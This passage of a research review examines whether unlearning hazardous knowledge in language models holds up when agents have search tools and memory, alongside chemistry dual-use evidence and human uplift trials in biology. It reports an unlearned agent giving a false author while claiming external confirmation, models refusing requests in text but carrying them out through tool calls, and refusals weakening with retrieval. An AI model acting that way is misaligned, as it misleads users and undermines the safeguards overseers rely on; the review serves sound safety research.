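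The fair comparison is therefore with the original model using the same tools, which scored 43.3 on Harry Potter and 74.6 on famous people. Any remaining gap between the two agents is the part of unlearning's effect that survives when both can search:

surviving share = (original with tools − unlearned with tools) / (original alone − unlearned alone)

For famous people, this is (74.6 − 68.6) / (57.7 − 44.6) = 6.0 / 13.1, or 46%. The researchers repeated the experiment with two larger models.

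| Model and subject | Original alone | Unlearned alone | Original with tools | Unlearned with tools | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, Harry Potter | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 | 48% |
| Qwen-3-4B, famous people | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 46% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Harry Potter | 17.7 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 32.9 | 26% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, famous people | 49.3 | 35.1 | 67.6 | 61.7 | 42% |
| Qwen-3-8B, famous people | 58.2 | 28.3 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 2% |

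On the smallest model, search tools cancelled slightly more than half of unlearning's effect, which is less dramatic than the figures of 71% or 183%. On Qwen-3-8B, they cancelled nearly all of it, even though unlearning had halved that model's score. This may be because Qwen-3-8B searches better and so depends less on what it remembers, but one model is weak evidence for a trend.

The tools account for most of the recovery. When the researchers ran the unlearned Qwen-3-4B in the agent software with the tools switched off, its score on famous people rose only from 44.6 to 45.8. Switching the tools on added another 22.8 points.

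Some of those points may still come from the model's memory. Without search, the unlearned model gave Robert Louis Stevenson's birthplace when asked where the horror writer Stephen King was born. With search, it reported finding nothing specific, then correctly answered Portland, Maine, "based on general knowledge". If that report is accurate, the fact was still in the model's weights and the search only prompted the model to use it. The researchers didn't count such cases. They could be common on this benchmark, because the model kept more than three quarters of its original score after unlearning.

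### Training an agent not to look

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called agentic tool unlearning. After ordinary unlearning, the model answers practice questions using simulated tools. A separate judge model scores each entire attempt, including the searches, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

On questions about the forget set, the judge gives the highest reward for refusing or giving an uninformative answer. It penalises the model for searching for the target, even if the search finds nothing, and penalises it most for revealing the fact in its final answer. On other questions, the judge rewards correct answers and penalises needless refusals, so the model can't score well by refusing everything.

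In the main experiment, the remedy did best on famous people, lowering the score from 68.6 to 47.5. Training the unlearned model to refuse lowered it only to 59.9. The remedy worked much better on Qwen-3-8B, where the score fell from 86.0 to 33.8. It also still worked when the researchers replaced several search tools with similar ones. However, Qwen-3-4B's score on related facts that it was supposed to keep fell from 60.6 to 55.8.

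The researchers concede that the remedy doesn't fully close the gap. After it, Qwen-3-4B with tools still scored above the unlearned model without them, at 47.5 against 44.6 on famous people and 15.8 against 9.7 on Harry Potter. They expect leaks when a tool returns the answer outright or material unlike anything in training. When they added instructions that forced the agent to search, its score on famous people rose as high as 59.6. The result also depended on the judge used in training, since a smaller judge lowered the score only to 53.1 and a slightly larger one only to 60.0.

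### Forgetting or refusal

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers use the term "unlearning" too loosely. They would reserve the term for methods that leave a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. Training a model to refuse doesn't meet that standard. They also point out that the famous-people benchmark has no retrained model for comparison, so it measures only how well a method suppresses knowledge.

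By this definition, agentic tool unlearning is closer to refusal than to forgetting. A model that had never read about Stephen King would look him up if it had a search engine and was asked where he was born. An agent trained not to look him up is less like that model than an ordinary unlearned agent is. It also has to recognise which questions to avoid, so it can't have forgotten the subject entirely.

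The scores support this reading. With tools off, the agent scored 45.8 before the extra training and 45.1 after, so the training barely changed what the model remembered. But the gain from turning the tools on fell from 22.8 points to 2.4.

The retrained agent sometimes gives a false answer instead of openly refusing. When asked about *The Lurking Fear*, it named Ramsey Campbell as the author and said that external knowledge confirmed this. The benchmark counts this as successful forgetting because the right name doesn't appear, but the answer would mislead a user.

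A developer may still need the model to refuse hazardous requests. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* says that true forgetting defends against every kind of attacker, including those with access to the weights. Shumailov and colleagues' argument about perfect unlearning implies that this can't hold for an agent with a search engine, because the agent can look up a forgotten fact. Only a change in the agent's behaviour, or in what its tools can reach, would prevent that.

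Refusals tend to weaken when a model gets tools. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that models refused harmful requests less often when they had retrieval, in some tests almost as rarely as models without refusal training. Adding safety instructions to the prompt only partly offset this. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that they would often refuse a request in text but carry it out through a tool call. In the worst case, a model used tool calls to carry out 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. Agentic tool unlearning avoids part of this problem because it trains the model on its tool calls as well as its text.

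The study leaves open whether the remedy would last in an open-weight model. Its deployer can change the prompts and tools, but the researchers report no test in which the deployer retrains the model, as anyone with the weights could. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested existing unlearning methods for Reflection AI, using harmless subjects such as geography and a programming language in place of hazardous knowledge. No method both removed a capability selectively and withstood further training. They conclude that unlearning after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today".

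Proud and Fram did not test agentic tool unlearning. Its second stage took only about two hours on a server with four consumer graphics cards and mainly changed how the model behaves, so there is little reason to expect the method to be much harder to undo than other refusal training.

### Memory as a channel

Many agents keep a persistent memory outside the model's weights, such as notes and summaries of earlier conversations. In *Agentic Unlearning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe "backflow", in which removed information can pass between the weights and this memory. If a developer removes a fact only from the weights, the agent may retrieve it from its notes. Deleting only the notes may also fail, because the model may state the fact again and save it in a new note.

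One method clears the agent's memory first, then trains the model to give uncertain answers on the forget set. Deleting the original note isn't enough because the agent may have copied its contents into a summary, so the method traces which summaries depend on which notes and removes a summary if all its sources are gone.

The test used a medical model and questions from professional exams. Clearing the memory lowered its accuracy on the forget set from 78% to 14%, while its accuracy on questions to be kept rose slightly from 54% to 56%. The benefit to the whole agent was much smaller. It answered 74.3% of the forget-set questions correctly after unlearning the weights alone, and 73.0% after clearing both the weights and the memory. Clearing both also made it harder for an outsider to tell which questions the model had trained on, which matters for privacy. The exam questions are a poor test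 of backflow, because a medical model can answer many of them from general knowledge without recovering any particular note.

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Secure Forgetting* that an agent may also regain deleted information by encountering it again and storing it. They delete the relevant memories and add instructions that steer the agent away from the subject, leaving the weights unchanged. Shi and Wang (2026) object in *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* that such an agent is still capable of the behaviour it was supposed to forget.

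Shi and Wang instead train the agent not to repeat a particular sequence of actions, while keeping its ability to finish the task in another way. One of their examples is a household robot that has learned to run the microwave for a hidden purpose while moving an alarm clock. This approach suits a bad habit but not hazardous knowledge, because a developer who removes hazardous knowledge also wants to block other ways of reaching the same result.

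Another option is to store facts outside the weights from the start. *Co-LMLM* (2026) trains a language model to look up facts in an external memory, so unlearning a fact means deleting its entry. Deleting an entry is much cleaner than editing weights, but it works only for whoever controls the memory. Someone who downloaded such a model could keep an old copy of the entries or connect a different database.

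### AUBench

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, introduced a benchmark called AUBench in October to test all three channels through which an agent can get information: its weights, its memory and its tool calls. They define recoverability by the worst case:

Rec(A) = sup over c and α of E[S(x; c, α)]

Here A is the agent, x is a question about the removed facts, c is the set-up (such as the model alone or with memory), and α is a permitted way of prompting the agent and letting it use tools. S measures how much of the removed fact the agent recovers, E averages this over the questions, and "sup" means the highest average that any combination of c and α can reach. Unlearning succeeds if Rec(A) stays below a chosen limit and the agent loses no more than a set amount of ability on everything else. Under this definition, a developer can't claim success by testing only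 the set-up in which the agent recovers the least.

The benchmark uses 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each, taken from an existing unlearning test. Because the authors are invented, a model can't have read about them before the experiment. Ten of them make up the forget set. The search tool covers 800 web pages stored offline, so search results stay the same from one run to the next.

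Lin and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to each of two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They scored answers by word overlap with a reference answer. The table shows averages over the six unlearned models.

| Set-up | Ten forgotten authors | Other 190 authors |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 29.7% | 34.9% |
| With memory | 33.7% | 56.8% |
| With search tool | 12.9% | 17.3% |
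| With both | 20.6% | 39.8% |

Testing the model alone can be badly misleading. One method lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the forgotten authors from 43.6% to 16.8%, the lowest score among the three methods. With memory and search available, the same model scored 36.9%, the highest of the three. The experiments used fixed prompts without a search for the most effective strategy, so 36.9% is a lower bound on the worst case.

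It is unclear how much of this increase is recovery, because the paper gives conflicting accounts of what the memory and web pages contained. A note on one figure states that neither held any record of the forgotten authors, but the dataset description lists records for all 200 authors and all 4,000 facts. In one example, an agent with memory correctly mentioned that the mother of Raven Marais, a forgotten author, was a zoologist, which the model alone had left out. The agent may have found this in memory, or the memory may have helped the model recall something left in its weights.

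If the stores didn't contain the facts, any increase must have a cause other than lookup. The scores with memory fit the figure note better. Adding memory raised the average by 21.9 points for the other authors but only 4.0 for the forgotten ones. The gains should have been more similar if memory had held equally good records of both groups.

The search tool results would be weak evidence about recovery even if the pages did contain the forgotten facts. Adding the tool halved the models' scores on the other authors, whose facts should have been available in either case. With search alone, Qwen3-8B gave empty answers to 24% to 58% of questions, depending on the unlearning method and the group of authors. If an agent fails to look up permitted facts, its scores can't show whether it would have found forbidden ones. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that these low scores limit what they can conclude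 about recovery through tools.

Scoring by word overlap makes low scores even harder to interpret. In the Raven Marais example, the agent with the search tool described a different invented author, Simon Makoni, and still scored 16.9%, which is about what the Llama models with the tool averaged on the forgotten authors. AUBench's definition of recoverability and its controlled setting are useful, but Chen and colleagues provide much better evidence that agents can find what a developer removed.

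### From lookup to synthesis

The questions in these two studies are about people and books, not hazardous knowledge, and usually have short answers that can be found on one page. Chen and colleagues gave their agent databases of the relevant passages and biographies. The agent has to find the passage itself, which makes the task harder than the open-book test in *Deep Ignorance*, but it does not have to combine information from several sources.

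A hazardous project would require that synthesis, and some of the necessary details may not be online, so the recovery rates for biographies can't be applied directly to hazardous subjects. The models in both studies are also small, and a more capable agent might do work that they can't.

The remedy would also be harder to apply to hazardous knowledge. A judge can readily tell that a search for Stephen King is aimed at the target, but research on a hazardous subject might involve many searches that each look like ordinary science. Penalising them all would make the agent much less useful to scientists, while allowing them would leave it able to collect the material.

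## Chemistry, where hazardous and ordinary knowledge overlap

Li and colleagues included chemistry in the WMDP benchmark but did not try to make models unlearn it, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. They therefore did not measure either effect.

### Why chemistry is hard to separate

Chemists make dangerous compounds with the same general methods they use for medicines, dyes and plastics. They apply a limited number of reaction types and purification techniques to a huge range of molecules. The danger usually lies in the choice of target and the purpose, which textbook accounts of a method don't cover. If a developer deletes only the facts about a dangerous target, the model keeps most of what a chemist would use to work them out again. Deleting the methods would also take them away from students and drug companies. This is the problem of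 deep unlearning, except that here the supporting facts make up most of an ordinary chemistry course.

Knowledge of toxicity also has both hazardous and ordinary uses. Doctors treating poisonings and factory safety officers need to know how substances harm the body. Li and colleagues focused mainly on offensive knowledge because unlearning defensive knowledge could prevent good uses. Even so, the largest category in the 412-question version of the chemistry test is called general knowledge, with 130 questions, compared with 78 on synthesis. A forget set covering similar categories would probably include a lot that working chemists need.

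Li and colleagues had reason to be cautious, since unlearning in the other two subjects had also damaged knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. In chemistry, unlearning would put organic chemistry at risk, a neighbouring subject that developers want their models to be good at. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists organic chemistry among the areas where the model leads on the company's own and its partners' benchmarks.

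Some developers remove chemical material from training data. OpenAI filtered out harmful chemical content for gpt-oss, but its rough check on the effect of removing data covered only biology. There are few measurements of how much hazardous chemistry a filter can remove, or how much it weakens a model's knowledge of the rest of the subject.

### A generator that proposed known weapons

The best-known evidence that a model can produce hazardous chemistry missing from its training data comes from a drug company. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) reported switching a molecule generator from designing medicines to designing toxic substances. The generator proposed the nerve agent VX and other known chemical warfare agents, along with thousands of new molecules. The researchers state that its training data did not include these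 nerve agents.

The exercise took only hours and required little change to the company's normal work. "It wasn't any different from something we had done before," Urbina says in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement from one researcher's university, describes the paper as a thought experiment that became a computational proof.

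If the statement about the training data is right, removing the known agents by name would not have stopped this generator from proposing them. It had learned how molecules in general are put together, and that knowledge applies to the agents too. A filter that also removed structurally similar molecules might have worked better, but it would have made the generator worse at designing medicines.

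However, the generator recovered only the identity of the known agents, which is public. The researchers recognised them by comparing its proposals with existing databases, so someone without that information would not have known which proposals were real weapons. Nobody made or tested the new molecules, so their toxicity was only a prediction. *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022) therefore goes further than the evidence when it introduces the work by saying that the model could design thousands of new biochemical weapons at least as toxic as VX. The researchers did not assess whether anyone could make the new molecules, and they did not publish the structures.

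Unlike the generator, which was a specialised design program, a language model can explain a procedure and help a user whose experiment has failed. It can also run design programs as tools.

### The first chemistry agents

Coscientist was one of two early systems that connected GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, to chemistry tools. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues described it in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023). The system could search the web, read technical documentation, run code and control laboratory robots. It planned ordinary syntheses and used the robots to carry out two well-known types of reaction common in drug development.

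In an earlier paper on the same system, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023), Boiko and colleagues also tested whether the agent would help make illegal drugs and chemical weapons. It offered a plan for four of the 11 substances and refused the other seven, five of them only after a search turned up more information about the substance. The researchers thought this protection would be easy to get around.

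A search can return the knowledge that a developer removed, but as those five cases show, it can also help the agent recognise that a request is dangerous. If a developer makes a model forget what a compound is used for, the model may no longer recognise a harmful request for it. This test is only weak evidence of that problem, because nobody had removed any knowledge from GPT-4 and 11 requests are a small sample.

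The second system, ChemCrow, had 18 tools for tasks such as searching the literature, looking up molecular properties and planning reactions. Bran, Cox and colleagues presented it in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (2024). ChemCrow planned the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts, which a robotic laboratory then made, and it helped chemists find a new coloured compound. Its developers added a check that halts the agent when a request involves a known chemical weapon.

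Both agents relied on their tools for much of their chemistry. A language model that had unlearned the subject could still pass a question to reaction-planning software and report the answer. The model's developer does not control what that software contains.

ChemCrow also showed that chemical ability can be hard to measure. Human chemists preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 without tools, but GPT-4 as the judge preferred the answers without tools, which were fluent but often wrong. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so neither system is a good guide to what current agents can do.

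### Knowledge tests since 2025

Newer models do well on tests of chemistry knowledge. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that human experts scored 43.3% on the WMDP chemistry questions and that every leading model it covered did significantly better. Beam and the 12 open-weight models that Reflection AI compared with it also scored higher than the experts. Reflection AI cautions that a higher score does not by itself show that a model can make chemical weapons.

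Open-ended questions are harder to pass by elimination. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, wrote more than 280 of these questions in each of chemistry and biology for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The questions cover general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory technique. Chemists with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 48% on the chemistry set, and biologists scored 38% on theirs. The best models beat the biologists' score by about 60%, and the institute says model performance in chemistry is quickly catching up.

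The institute also tested whether models could diagnose problems in experiments. Experts scored 38% on these questions in chemistry and 44% in biology, and every leading model the institute now tests outscores them. The most striking result, a score almost 90% above the expert baseline, appears to be for biology because it is given against the 44% baseline. Other language models graded the answers, and the institute says it is still working on how to validate such graders. Validation is important given the problems with using GPT-4 to judge ChemCrow.

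These tests compare a model with an expert working alone, so they don't measure uplift. The institute reports one uplift result, but it concerns virology.

Models may also be less well guarded in chemistry than in biology. The institute often found it much easier to get past safeguards on topics other than biological misuse, though it does not give a separate result for chemistry. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that two open-weight Qwen models refused only 31.1% and 33.7% of one set of hazardous chemistry questions. If developers leave chemistry knowledge in a model because the drawbacks of removing it are too great, they rely more on refusals.

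### Few controlled trials

Controlled human trials in chemistry are very rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, listed a human uplift trial for only one of them, Anthropic, and that trial was about biological weapons. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes results from two more uplift trials, both in biology. Reflection AI also ran a human trial in biology but tested Beam on chemistry with multiple-choice questions.

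The main exception is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons separately, using a model that had not yet been released. Of the ten earlier studies used for comparison, nine dealt wholly or mainly with biology, and the tenth combined several kinds of weapon.

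The 137 participants in the chemistry part had each taken at least one college-level chemistry course but had not completed a chemistry degree. They wrote plans for an imagined attack and did no laboratory work. One group of 47 had only an internet search engine, and another of 45 had the model from the start. The remaining 45 planned with the search engine on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second.

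The researchers compared plans written from scratch with and without the model, and the third group's plans before and after revision. Experts who did not know which plans had involved the model rated them for technical quality and for operational matters, such as whether security forces would stop the plot. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least 10% of the rating scale in both comparisons.

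Chemistry did not meet that standard. The experts found no technical uplift, although revised plans did better on some operational measures. The study did find material uplift in radiological planning, so its method could detect an effect.

The operational gain is hard to attribute to the model because the third group also had four extra hours on the second day to improve plans they had already spent six hours on. Some of the improvement could have come from the extra time, and no group revised its plans without the model. A group that returned for a second day with only a search engine would have shown how much the extra time contributed.

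The lack of technical uplift is more informative, because experts judged the model's chemistry instructions to be at expert level or better in 69% of cases, the highest share of the four subjects. Yet participants did not produce better technical plans with the model than with a search engine. They may have already been able to find what they needed online, or they may not have been able to make full use of what the model told them. Either way, judging the model by its answers alone would have led someone to expect more uplift than the study found.

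A result below the threshold does not rule out a small effect. The study also tested one model, and more capable ones have come out since. It compared people with and without that model, so it did not directly test whether removing chemistry knowledge from the model would have made a difference.

### Expert ratings

Anthropic's evidence on chemistry for Mythos 5.1 comes from specialists who worked with the model on dangerous scenarios and then rated its help from 0 to 4. They generally used an earlier version with safeguards removed and web search available. Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning its help was comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it a 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search.

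The ratings are so far apart that their average would mean little. The third expert may have asked about a harder problem, or may have known enough to see faults that the others missed. Anthropic describes no control group for these exercises, and all its automated tests in this area were biological. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises the company for relying on so few experts and for disclosing no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, but agrees that the model probably can't replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon.

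As a precaution, Anthropic assumes its model can give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical training, and it uses classifiers to block dangerous exchanges and controls who is exempt from them. It also sells the same weights in two forms, with stricter safeguards for the general public than for vetted users. This avoids the trade-off that troubled Li and colleagues, because legitimate chemists can still use a model that knows chemistry. This approach would not work for an open-weight model, because users can remove the classifiers.

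### Materials, equipment and skill

Making a chemical weapon takes more than knowledge. Li and colleagues note that someone avoiding the authorities can't rely on the large chemical suppliers and will usually have to work outside a regulated laboratory. Reactions that need carefully controlled conditions are much harder to carry out there. A model can explain a procedure, but it can't provide the materials or equipment, and buying them can attract attention even if the conversation with the model did not.

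The need for skill is a less secure barrier, because models are getting better at diagnosing failed experiments. But they also make mistakes that a beginner might not notice. The specialists who tested Mythos 5.1 across biology and chemistry found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures for yields and doses that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others included them in their plans.

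Past plots give some idea of how much these barriers matter. Gupta and colleagues draw on a database of 387 chemical plots by non-state groups or individuals who apparently intended to release an agent. The plotters used one in 214 cases (55%), but only 11 of the 387 plots (3%) caused 100 or more casualties.

The experts in the planning study rated mass casualties as more likely than this record suggests. On average, the technical experts gave the model-assisted plans an 11% chance of releasing the agent and the same chance of causing mass casualties, which implies that nearly every release would cause them. In the database, about 5% of actual releases did. The study asked participants to plan for mass casualties, which many real plotters may not have attempted, but the gap is still a reason to treat the experts' estimates with caution.

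In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue that policy on unconventional weapons has come to focus on nightmare scenarios at the expense of likely ones. Officials still raise the possibility of AI-assisted chemical weapons. On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned that rogue actors might use AI to develop them, according to EconoTimes' *MI6 Chief Warns AI May Help Rogue Actors Develop Chemical Weapons*. Her warning is a judgement about what could happen and includes no measurement of how much a model helps.

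The barriers outside the model also need people and money to maintain them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons. In *Time To Fund the OPCW*, Erath (2026) points out that these weapons have still killed thousands of people since 1993. In *Chemical Security Is National Security*, Koblentz (October 2026) reported that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying them. Developers who leave chemistry in their models partly because materials are hard to obtain rely on controls that they do not run and that governments can weaken.

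## Human trials in biology, and what people gain beyond the internet

In the chemistry planning study, a model gave expert-level answers but people didn't write better technical plans with it than with a search engine. Researchers have run more trials like this in biology, including one in a working laboratory. They bear on knowledge removal because removal can only take away help that a model would otherwise have given. If P is the share of people who succeed at a task, then

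uplift = P(intact model + internet) − P(internet alone)

effect of removal = P(intact model + internet) − P(same model after removal + internet)

Removing facts from a model changes little if people can easily find them online. But a model may also help by picking the one useful paper out of hundreds, explaining it to a beginner, or working out why an experiment failed. If the uplift comes from this kind of help, the effect of removal depends on how much the gaps in the model's knowledge make that help worse.

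The trials so far measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with the internet alone. Removing hazardous knowledge from the model could reduce their performance by roughly that much at most, unless the altered model misled them so badly that they did worse than with the internet alone.

### The trials of 2024

In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial of whether GPT-4 helped people answer questions about creating a biological threat. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and some in each group had only the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than biologists without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

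RAND, a US research organisation, published a trial the same year in which 36 people planned biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two AI models. Experts judged how workable the plans were. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans, and those made with the other slightly higher, but again the differences weren't significant. The models also refused some requests, so the result partly reflects their safeguards.

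These trials were reasonable evidence that the models of 2023 gave people little help beyond what the internet already offered. But both were too small to rule out a modest gain, and neither involved laboratory work.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains with models from 2025. The researchers, mostly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave 57 novices hard computer-based ("in silico") problems from eight benchmarks.

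Ten of the novices had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long coding task, with or without models. Those with models could consult several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

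Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but also that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is closer to 3.5 times. The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, since the paper describes its interval as an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are p/(1 − p), where p is accuracy. At 5% accuracy the odds are 0.053, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives 0.219, or 18% accuracy. The gain is large on either measure, but novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

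The average hides big differences between tasks.

| Task | Mean score, internet only | Mean score, with models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Designing DNA fragments with code | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology design problem | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Experts had taken four of the benchmarks without models, and novices with models beat them on three. On the questions about human pathogens, for example, the novices scored 41.3% and the experts 31.0%. The experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their scores probably understate what they could do with more time.

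On most of the benchmarks, the best model alone did better than novices using models. In molecular biology, a model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' score. Many novices evidently didn't get the best answer from the models, or got it and chose another. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. This exception is less convincing because a few participants had found some of the questions online.

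The study's main weakness is its size, since only ten people provided the results for six of the eight benchmarks. Comparing each person with themselves helps, but ten people can't represent novices in general. Some participants also already had experience testing models or writing prompts.

### What kind of help the models gave

Almost all the participants with models used them for research, and 80.5% got direct answers to key questions. When Zhang and colleagues asked which kind of help was most useful, 35% chose explanations of concepts, 25% chose finding information, and 12% chose spotting errors.

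Based on the participants' written answers, the researchers suspect a different ranking, in which corrections account for more of the gain than explanations do. Access to models raised the share of responses that corrected a major error by 37 percentage points, and the share that listed sources by 16 points. It made no clear difference to how often people explained things or did their own research. This ranking is tentative, because the researchers used language models to label the responses and the interval for corrections runs from about 6 to 67 points.

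If they are right, removal might have a larger effect than the participants' opinions suggest. A filtered model may still be able to find sources, since that takes a search engine and some idea of what to look for. But noticing a mistake in a novice's plan usually takes background knowledge of the subject, and the novice won't know to search for a mistake that neither the novice nor the model has noticed.

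The long virology problem suggests the opposite. The researchers gave everyone the published paper behind the problem, and models then provided no benefit. Zhang and colleagues think that supplying the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, a model would have helped mainly by finding the right document, which an unlearned model with a search engine might also find. But the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for human participants, so this task is weak evidence for any conclusion.

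Refusals seem to have had little effect on the results. Nearly 90% of participants with models did not indicate any difficulty getting past the safeguards. In Reflection AI's trial of Beam, by contrast, refusals may have held people back.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices with physical work. The study had 153 participants, compared with ten at most in earlier public studies of this kind. They were mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

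The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers kept the tasks separate and used low-risk materials. They gave participants a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, and the scientists who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

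Hong and colleagues chose completion of three core tasks as the main measure before the trial. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio between these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, breaks the results down by task in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

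| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though the one for growing cells comes close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who kept up their attendance, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). The model group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. These are the best signs of uplift in the trial, but the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so a single significant result is weaker evidence.

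People with models also got further into the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group completed each step except the last step of assembling DNA. After seeing the results, they devised an analysis that combined all five tasks, and estimated that models make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

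The trial's results are compatible with both no benefit and a doubling of the success rate. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, which left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results are good evidence against the very large effect the researchers had planned for, but weak evidence that models made no difference.

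### How participants used the models

The model group sent 23 prompts a day on average, but the heaviest users did no better at growing cells. Two-fifths of the group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without them grew more confident that models would have helped.

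The kind of task mattered too. The models could give participants good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often made mistakes about which materials to use for assembling DNA. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than the internet group but weren't noticeably better at asking for the right ones.

Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. An expert can discard bad suggestions, so a model that does well on questions written by experts can still be a poor guide for a beginner. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, adds in a post for METR (2026) that such trials measure both what a model can do and how well people use it. They may therefore understate what more practised users could achieve.

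The trial's results surprised most people who had tried to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with a record of accurate forecasts, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is for beginners.

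Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or costs $1 trillion. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found a success rate of 25% with models and 5% without. They made these revisions without knowing how much of the failure had begun with a bad plan.

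### Bad plans and bad technique

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published a reanalysis of the trial titled *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on DNA assembly. This task starts with planning at a computer, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way of joining them before they did anything by hand.

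In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with access to models requested materials, and 56 of those requested the correct ones. Only 12 of the 56 (21%) completed the task. The other 44 had apparently planned correctly but failed at the lab work, so a lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

However, many of the 56 had requested the right pieces of DNA along with others, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted based on what each person used in their last attempt. They found that 33 people chose the right pieces, but four of them used an unsuitable method. The other 29 had plans that could have worked, and the same 12 people who succeeded make up 41% of that group.

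The overall success rate is a product of two shares, which makes it easier to see what changed:

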